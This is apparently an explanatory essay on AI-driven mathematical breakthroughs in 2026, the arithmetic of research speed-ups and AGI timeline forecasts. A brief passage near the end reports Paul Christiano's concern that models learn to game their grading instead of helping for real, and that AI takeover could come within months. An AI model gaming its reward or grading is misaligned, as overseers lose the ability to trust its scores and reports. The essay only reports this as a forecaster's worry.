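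None of these systems could take an arbitrary open problem and prove an answer. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left more than a thousand of them. But the model had only found papers that already contained the answers, as Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of Erdős problems, had marked them "open" because he didn't know of a solution.

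Original proofs followed within months. On 4 January 2026 two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. Nobody could find an earlier proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures in the next few years, but it took less time than that.

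### The results of 2026

From May onwards, the problems were ones that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

| Date | Problem and when it arose | What the result settled | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture, 1946 | False: points in a plane can have more equal distances than Erdős thought | OpenAI, internal |
| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture, 1939 | False in three or more dimensions: a polynomial map can be reversible near every point but not as a whole | Claude Fable 5 |
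| September | Navier–Stokes problem, 1930s | Whether the equations of fluid flow can develop infinite values | OpenAI, internal |
| 5 October | 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses, 1990s onwards | False: methods exist that beat two supposed speed limits in computing | Anthropic, internal |
| Early November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, 2009 | True: on most random inputs, quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data | Anthropic, internal |
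| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis, 1859 | True: prime numbers follow the standard estimate as closely as Riemann supposed | Claude, internal |
| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, open in this form since 1982 | False: "exotic" four-dimensional spheres exist | OpenAI, internal |

The list could be much longer. On 23 November Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation. OpenAI published nine more papers the next day, and Google published six the day after that, according to therandomarchivist in *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*.

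People contributed to these results in very different ways. OpenAI obtained most of its October results from a single prompt, using about three hours' worth of computing for each. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened a proof that an Anthropic model had produced. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a research system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence, using another Anthropic model, found the Aaronson–Ambainis proof on the third day of a run.

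A famous result may also have little practical value. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. The usual method takes about *n*² steps, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could have a lower exponent. A new method lowers it to 1.9992, which would reduce the number of steps by about 1% for a list of a million numbers, before counting any overhead. The result matters because researchers had used the assumption to argue that many other problems had no faster solution either, and those arguments no longer hold.

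The four-dimensional result concerns two ways of comparing shapes. In topology, two shapes count as the same if one can be stretched into the other without tearing. A stricter rule also requires the change to be smooth, with no creases. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) recounts how John Milnor found seven-dimensional spheres in 1956 that match the ordinary one under the first rule but not the second. Nobody knew whether such spheres also existed in four dimensions.

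OpenAI's model constructed such spheres. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, its computer-checked proof shows that they exist but doesn't cover everything in the six accompanying papers, such as the claim that there are infinitely many. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had obtained similar results but chose not to publish them, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026), which cites Nature. Two companies had evidently made similar discoveries at about the same time.

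### Equal distances and prime numbers

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n* pairs, because most points have four nearest neighbours.

Erdős saw that a grid could do better still if the unit was longer than the distance between neighbours. Suppose the unit is five grid steps. A point then has 12 partners at that distance, four of them five steps along its row or column and eight of them three steps one way and four the other, so the grid has about 6*n* pairs. Larger grids allow distances with even more partners, but the number of partners grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

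The AI found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of partners grows as a fixed power of *n*. Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) quotes OpenAI, which called this a "polynomial improvement". The construction uses algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation if a person had written it.

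The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and 1. It concerns the zeta function:

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots = \prod_{p\ \text{prime}} \frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

The left side adds a term for every whole number, and the right side multiplies a term for every prime, so the function contains information about how the primes are spread out. The formula works when the real part of *s* is above 1, and mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to other complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4 and the other negative even numbers. Riemann hypothesized that every other zero has a real part of one half.

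These zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is too high by only 38,263. Each zero adds a ripple to the error as the numbers get larger, and a zero with a larger real part adds a faster-growing ripple. If all the real parts are one half, the error for primes up to *x* is always below

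$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

for any *x* above a few thousand. At a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million. Checking more primes by computer could never establish such a limit for all numbers. Many other theorems in number theory began with the words "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a proof makes them unconditional.

Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He steered the search towards a promising approach, and Claude went well beyond him near the end. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The proof was 17 million lines long, and independent groups confirmed it within a day. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines.

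Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. Kevin Buzzard, who was on the team that checked it, told Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not know what it was. They are still working out whether it contains new theory or an exceptionally large combination of existing ideas.

### How many years of progress?

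A problem's age shows how long ago someone posed it, not how much work the answer took or when it would otherwise have arrived. The ages of the problems in the table's seven rows add up to roughly 500 years, but that total doesn't measure how much research sped up. By the same method, Andrew Wiles's 1994 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would count as more than 350 years of progress, yet nobody concluded that mathematics had sped up 350-fold that year.

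A better conversion would be based on how much sooner the answer came. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and only a week before the result, forecasters had put it at 2035. By those estimates, the proof came 9 to 24 years early. But the estimates were guesses about AI, and they don't show how long people would have taken without it. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 940-page draft of a different proof, written without AI, though by his own account it is far from ready. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that other mathematicians are still working through it. If the draft or a successor turns out to be right, AI may have brought the answer forward by only a few years.

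Counting how quickly problems on a fixed list are solved avoids guessing what would have happened otherwise. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by August 2026. The next two were solved within three months, about 200 times as fast. But a multiplier based on three events is nearly worthless, and this pace can't last because only four problems are left.

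On Bloom's list of Erdős problems, 111 changed from "open" to "solved" over the 20 months to August 2025, or about 5.6 a month. By mid-February 2026, AI tools had helped close about 100, according to Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026). If nearly all of these came in the previous six months, the rate had tripled. But many were existing solutions that AI had found, and Semafor credits ChatGPT with an original, valid proof in at least two cases. The earlier 111 also included rediscoveries. The tripling is therefore mostly evidence of faster searching for existing solutions, rather than faster discovery of new ones.

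Announcements of successes also leave out the failures. OpenAI's October release included solutions to 372 of roughly 4,000 problems, or 9%, but the company hasn't said which ones its model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). It is also unknown how much people helped or what the unsuccessful attempts cost.

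Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models the same 68 open conjectures, with a budget of $300 each and no human help. Bloom chose some of the hardest and most interesting questions on his list. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other models solved none. The test may understate the models' ability, because a model that finds a correct argument still has to write it in Lean, sometimes after rebuilding standard results that Lean's library lacks. But it does show that the models of August 2026 couldn't reliably solve a major problem for a few hundred dollars.

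On 6 October the AI researcher Will Depue asked two models to rank the discoveries of the previous three years by importance. In Claude Fable 5.1's top 100, 59 came from that day's release, 28 were earlier AI discoveries and 13 were human. By this ranking, people had made just over four discoveries of that standard a year, so the release contained nearly 14 years' worth.

This is the closest anyone has come to measuring a decade's discoveries in a year, and it depends entirely on a language model's judgments. ProofAtlas's list has the same weakness. *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) explains that language models judge importance by comparing pairs of problems, and that part of a problem can have its own place on the list. Models may also rank a solution to a famous problem above a new theory, whose importance can take decades to emerge.

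Experts' own lists provide some support for the models' judgement. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, found that the October release had solved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Matt Zaremsky's group had spent four years on one of the other problems, the Boone–Higman conjecture, and was making about one breakthrough a year. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, so Anthropic cannot have picked it afterwards because it turned out to be easy. Mowshowitz makes this point in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quoting the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

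Later use is the most convincing test of a discovery, but also the slowest. The unit distance result did well on this test within days, when four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. But most of the 2026 results are too new to have been used much. The October release included a method that lowers the theoretical exponent for multiplying large grids of numbers from about 2.37 to 2.25. Nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice, but a practical version could be widely used, because AI systems use most of their computing for such multiplications.

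### A backlog that AI can clear only once

Even a correct count of the October results wouldn't give a rate that could continue, because OpenAI was working through a backlog. Mathematicians had accumulated those problems over more than a century, and OpenAI tried about 4,000 of them within weeks.

Existing models could also have found some of the solutions before anyone asked them to. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results from an early version of Astra, including the first proof that non-sofic groups, a kind of algebraic structure, exist. Two public models then proved the same thing in ordinary chat windows, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. So the date of a result shows when somebody tried a good enough model on the right problem, which may be months after such a model first existed. As a result, discoveries arrive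 in bursts even when the models' ability rises smoothly.

Good questions may be slow to replace once they are solved. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so solving problems on an industrial scale could leave the field short of new ones. AI might also learn to pose good questions, but Gans notes that it has not yet proved better than people at this. Good questions had clearly not run out by December, since the Riemann and Poincaré results came after the October release and were at least as hard as anything in it.

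### More papers than discoveries

Researchers post early versions of their papers on arXiv, a free public server. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, as arXiv reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. The cap doesn't limit how many people can submit, and submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

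These figures are a poor measure of the number of discoveries. OpenAI put its 722 October manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so they didn't add to arXiv's total. If they had been posted there, they would have made up less than 2% of a month's submissions. Even if every new paper were as valuable as the old ones, a doubling in two years would be growth of about 41% a year, far below a tenfold pace.

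Producing a correct result no longer takes much training either. By late November a sixteen-year-old using GPT-6.2 Astra had a public catalogue of 168 proofs, counterexamples and partial solutions, 87 of them fully checked in Lean. Bloom complains of 100- to 200-page papers in which AI has found the proof, checked it and written it up, and which no human has read or will read. One remedy, proposed in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, is to reward researchers less for the number of results and more for judging which ones matter. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes an attempt to judge significance in advance by having mathematicians sort open problems into tiers.

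### Why mathematics came first

The program Lean can check a mathematical proof automatically, without a laboratory, which also makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning. Failed attempts use only computing time, so a company can try thousands of problems and keep the few hundred solutions that work. In biology, each attempt may require cells, animals or patients.

Most of the raw material is also available as text. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said that OpenAI's proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis used many ideas that people had toyed with but never combined. A model trained on the whole literature is well placed to combine such ideas. By contrast, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic theory of quantum gravity, and physicists would still have needed experiments to test one.

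AlphaFold's success in biology in 2022 depended on a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had spent half a century measuring. Few other questions in biology have an archive like that. Stanford HAI found that AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs cluster in fields with good existing data, and that testing new ideas by experiment remains slow and expensive.

Nobody knows how much of science resembles mathematics in this respect. MICDE's *Scientific Challenge Atlas*, a project at the University of Michigan, aims to list the important open problems limited only by reasoning and computation. Its organisers say nobody has studied the question systematically, but they expect a meaningful fraction of important open problems to qualify. If they are right, some other fields could have a burst of results like the one in mathematics without waiting for faster laboratories.

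### The slowest part of a project

When AI speeds up only part of a project, the rest soon takes up most of the time. If *f* is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

A ten-month project might involve four months of reading, analysis and writing, and six months of experiments. If AI does the first part 20 times as fast, that part takes about six days. The whole project still takes 6.2 months, so it finishes only 1.6 times as fast.

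| Share of time that AI speeds up | Whole project, if that part is 20 times as fast | Whole project, if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 times as fast | 1.7 times |
| 70% | 3.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 6.9 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 10.3 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 16.8 times | 100 times |

AI can make a project ten times faster only if it speeds up work that took at least 90% of the original time. If the share is exactly 90%, that work has to become instantaneous. If AI makes the work twenty times faster, the share has to be nearly 95%. This is plausible in pure mathematics when the project consists of finding and checking a proof. If people also have to understand the result, that step takes most of the remaining time, and Hindustan Times expects it to take months or years for the Riemann proof.

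The formula assumes that the project keeps the same steps. AI can sometimes remove a step. For example, a good AlphaFold prediction can save a laboratory from measuring a protein's structure. AI can also help researchers choose experiments that are more likely to work, so they need fewer. Such changes could raise the limit a good deal, but only in fields where predictions are accurate enough to replace some experiments.

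Scientists' own reports suggest that the overall gain is still modest. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. With that saving, a scientist working 45 hours a week would do what once took 52, a gain of about 16%. The formula gives the same result if AI speeds up a seventh of the week twentyfold. People often misjudge how much time AI saves them, and Google sells AI, but the figure would have to be far too low for the true pace to be anywhere near tenfold.

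In the same survey, about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. For example, a laboratory that has 12 ideas a year but can test only ten adds two to its backlog each year. If AI doubles the number of ideas to 24, the laboratory still tests ten, and its backlog grows by 14 a year. Its discoveries increase only if AI also helps it choose better ideas to test.

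## What forecasters expect and how they have done

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Later that month the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. By then METR had reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had about doubled. The two forecasts differ largely because forecasters disagree about what will follow that doubling, and forecasting methods differ widely in how they account for such a change of pace.

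### Extending a trend

The simplest method is to fit a line to past results and extend it. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used a straight line to predict future models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, and then an S-shaped curve to convert those ratings into benchmark scores. The team tested six such methods on 38 existing models before choosing this one. In February 2025 it predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. It warned that this might be too low, because nearly all its data predated reasoning models. The best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, slightly below the forecast.

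A trend line doesn't explain what causes the trend, so it can't predict a change of slope. After a change, the forecaster has to decide which part of the line to continue. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and it would take about 3.8 more doublings to reach a working month of about 167 hours. Models would reach month-long tasks in spring 2028 if the time horizon doubles every seven months, or in spring 2027 if it doubles every four.

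Benjamin Todd made forecasts in early 2025, when nobody knew whether the faster trend of 2024 would last. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he says that many of them fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so those forecasts were too low.

### Modelling the feedback loop

A model of the feedback loop can predict a change of slope because it includes a possible cause. It needs an estimate of how much AI already helps with AI research and how quickly that help is growing. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start with a simple version. They call the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers "uplift", and assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

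$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Here *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at some milestone, *d* is the doubling time and *T* is the time until the milestone. The milestone is an automated coder, AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put *u* at 2, *d* at 5 months and *U* at 20. These values give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and an automated coder in May 2028.

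The date depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. If *u* were 1.2, the top of the range METR found in a trial with developers, the date would be May 2029. If *d* were 3.5 months, roughly what Anthropic's staff surveys imply, it would be November 2027.

This simple version still only extends a trend. The project's full model also allows for AI speeding up progress in general, and for slower growth in computing power and staff. Even so, the November news was unlikely under the model. Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The group derived that factor from METR's report.

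The group responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. Lifland and colleagues reported in November that in half of those futures, AI could replace the human researchers by February 2027. The date moved later when the simulations also had to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

This filtering treats 1.7 as known, although the METR estimates behind it are very uncertain. A more basic problem is that the model itself may be wrong, since it gave such a low probability to what happened. If it is wrong, its few matching simulations aren't a reliable guide to the future. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

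They also tried several simpler projections. Extending the recent rise in "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, gave a date in July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI can take over gave late 2027, and a projection from the staff's reports of higher productivity gave mid-2028. These projections draw heavily on recent data from a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

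### Pooling people's judgement

Another approach is to ask many people for a number and take the median. People can consider evidence that no formula includes, and one wild guess hardly affects the median. But a poll has no rule for handling a change of slope, so each person decides whether the change is real, and the median moves only when people near the middle change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel asks about AI both experts and superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records at predicting world events.

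### Forecasts in late 2026

The best-known forecasts are about different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable. The table mentions Sentinel, a forecasting group; Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, co-founders of Google DeepMind; Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast; and Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

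| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company would choose AI researchers over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI": AI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
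| Hassabis | AGI: AI has every human cognitive ability, including those of the greatest scientists and artists | 2028 or 2029 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | AI takes over from humans | "High risk" within three years |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
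| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single influence on the AI Futures Project. Eli Lifland's median date for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause would not prove its dates wrong.

Others reacted less strongly. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also thinks people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because METR largely confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying. Not everyone had believed the companies. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Sentinel brought its date forward from 2031, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'*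 (2026).

Mathematics was a major reason Patel changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Hassabis, however, had said in January that solving Erdős problems does not bring a system close to AGI as he defines it, which would require something like inventing general relativity. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, in which a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive that theory.

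Hassabis has quickly shortened his forecast for AGI. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he expected it in five to ten years, in May 2026 around 2030, and in October within two to three years. The late end of his range moved from 2035 to 2029 in ten months. The article attributes part of this change to progress with agents. It also notes that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason to give the exact dates less weight. Marcus, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, accepts Hassabis's definition of AGI but predicts that nothing will meet it this decade.

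Legg's forecast has been steadier. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes his original forecast of a 50% chance by 2028, and CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says he was still "comfortable" with it in September 2026. He gave a provisional figure of 65% on 25 November, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He would count minimal AGI as achieved only if teams with full access to the system searched for months without finding a typical human task that it failed. He expects full AGI, which resembles Hassabis's definition, to take another three to six years. On his original timeline, that means the early 2030s, well after the date Hassabis now gives.

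Christiano's forecast is about loss of control, so it depends on safeguards as well as AI's abilities. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) explains his worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. In listing reactions to METR's report, Mowshowitz includes Christiano's predictions and says he considers a takeover possible within 6 to 12 months.

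Erdil gave his figures in a debate on 27 November, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). METR's report had come out three weeks earlier and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis one week earlier, but his median was still 14 years away. He nevertheless gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. In August, Lifland put the automated coder's median arrival at January 2030, but gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Forecasters whose medians are a decade apart can therefore agree that a wide range of dates is possible.

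### A direct question about threefold progress

None of these forecasts gives the probability of a particular pace. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters for the probability of a pace multiplier of 3, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

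The median forecast was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought that training compute was unlikely to grow much faster than before, and that improvements made after pretraining were the most likely source of a speed-up.

They then gave new estimates on the assumption that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Seeing AI succeed at such projects would therefore remove most of the disagreement between the groups. The forecasters would have learned little from success at day-long research tasks, since many already expected AI to master those by 2027.

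They disagreed much more about the effects on society. The study covered four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy use within a year and an increase in disasters on the scale of Covid-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold speed-up. The experts generally took threefold progress to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. Superforecasters doubted this, citing physical limits and human intervention.

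The study had only 18 participants, so a different selection could easily have changed the medians. On several questions, individual answers differed by orders of magnitude. The study also came out in August 2025, before Anthropic's trend steepened. The two-year period has to end before 2029, so it must begin by the end of 2026. A threefold pace that started in 2028 would probably come too late to count.

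### Too slow on mathematics, too fast on SWE-bench

Forecasters' largest error on record was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey on when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI did so in less than two years.

The table combines figures from Todd's article, Apollo Research and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

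| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (Todd, 2025) | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd, 2025) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
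| SWE-bench Verified (*AI 2027*, April 2025) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (AI 2025 survey) | 88% by end of 2025 | 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified (Apollo Research, February 2025) | 87% by January 2026 | 81% at end of 2025 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. He says one mistake was treating percentage points as equal steps, when a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%.

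That mistake makes forecasts too low near the bottom of a benchmark and too high near the top, which fits the table. FrontierMath scores were still low when Todd made his forecast, while SWE-bench Verified scores had already reached 72% when *AI 2027* came out. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Apollo Research used an S-shaped curve, which allows for this effect, and its forecast was still too high.

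Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting model, known as Bio Anchors, came close on spending and the price of computing. But Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by 30% a year, when the actual figure was 200%, according to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, efficiency would improve 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts did too, though by less, and that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Anyone who took the leaders' six-month predictions to mean 6 to 18 months would have done well. But most of these forecasts cover the same 18 months, and their errors have a common cause, which is that people doubted the faster trend would last and it did. The forecasts are therefore effectively one test, and they don't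 show that the same people will underestimate the next change of pace. Most forecasters correctly expected AI not to have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* described AI automating coding and then its own research during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented this as a fast scenario, centred on the single most likely year rather than the team's median. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), had held up well. Astral Codex Ten said it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

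In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August their estimate was 70% to 90%. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point. The scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently had not happened.

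AI's help to researchers, the measure closest to the scenario's plot, at first fell furthest short of the scenario. Second Thoughts objected that this help was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed the shortfall mainly to having overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. By November, the AI Futures Project judged that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that change probably reflects real progress, but the earlier figure was based on the team's own guesses and the later one on METR's. Naam's figures for real tasks inside OpenAI also fall well short of the scenario.

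Forecasters have also moved their dates both later and earlier. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the odds of fully automated AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. The AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts at the end of that year, and Kokotajlo gave a date of "around 2030", as The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* reported. His median forecast for the automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August.

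It was sensible for forecasters to revise their dates in response to the 2026 evidence, some of which was strong. But they tend to follow recent data, and had moved their dates later only months before progress sped up. If growth slows in 2027, the dates they forecast in November could prove too early for the same reason.

### From a multiplier of 2 to a multiplier of 10

If METR's multiplier of about 2 for Anthropic in October 2026 doubles every year, it will reach 10 after

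$$\log_2\frac{10}{2} \approx 2.3 \text{ years}$$

or in early 2029. The first 12 months to contain a full decade's progress would run from about July 2028 to July 2029, because the pace would be below 10 at the start of that period and above it at the end. If the multiplier stays at 2, it never reaches 10.

The starting point matters less than the growth rate. A multiplier that doubled every year from October 2026 would reach 10 in about 2.9 years if it started at 1.3, and in 1.7 years if it started at 3. One that started at 2 and doubled every two years would not reach 10 until 2031.

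Nobody has established that the multiplier doubles yearly, or that it grows at all. The AI Futures Project used figures of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November for AI's own contribution, which would imply much faster growth. The part above 1 rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it kept multiplying at that rate, it would reach 9 around November 2027, making the multiplier 10. This projection rests on two uncertain points, but it helps explain why the group's dates are so early.

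In the spring of 2026, Todd listed signs that would help tell a lasting acceleration from a temporary one, and the first results were mixed. He expected Claude Mythos Preview to have an 80% time horizon of about six hours if it really was six months' progress in two months, but its time horizon was about four hours. Another sign was whether the next models would beat the old trend. Claude Opus 4.7 barely did, but Anthropic's later unreleased models clearly did. Todd also listed the price of renting AI chips, which had risen 30% in four months after years of falling by about 30% a year. Companies should bid that price up further if AI workers become much more valuable, but a chip shortage would also raise it.

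The most direct test is how quickly Anthropic's best score rises on the AECI, the company's internal index of AI ability. The earlier pace was about 15 points a year, so a steady multiplier of 2 would mean about 30 points a year.

| Time since October 2026 | Gain if the multiplier stays at 2 | Gain if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15 points | 18 points |
| 12 months | 30 points | 43 points |
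| 24 months | 60 points | 130 points |

In April 2027 the two paths would be only three points apart, about the margin of error for a single leading model on Epoch's public index. By October 2027 the gap would be 13 points, enough to tell the paths apart even if one model were unusually good or bad. The comparison should include unreleased models, and Anthropic would have to keep adding tests that its best models still fail.

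## What a faster pace asks of institutions

Suppose a government notices a problem with AI and takes three years to agree on a law and bring it into force. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 4.3 months, its average rate since 2023, it will double more than eight times before the law applies. If the best model could do one-hour tasks when work on the law began, its successors could do tasks of about 330 hours, or two months of full-time work, by the end.

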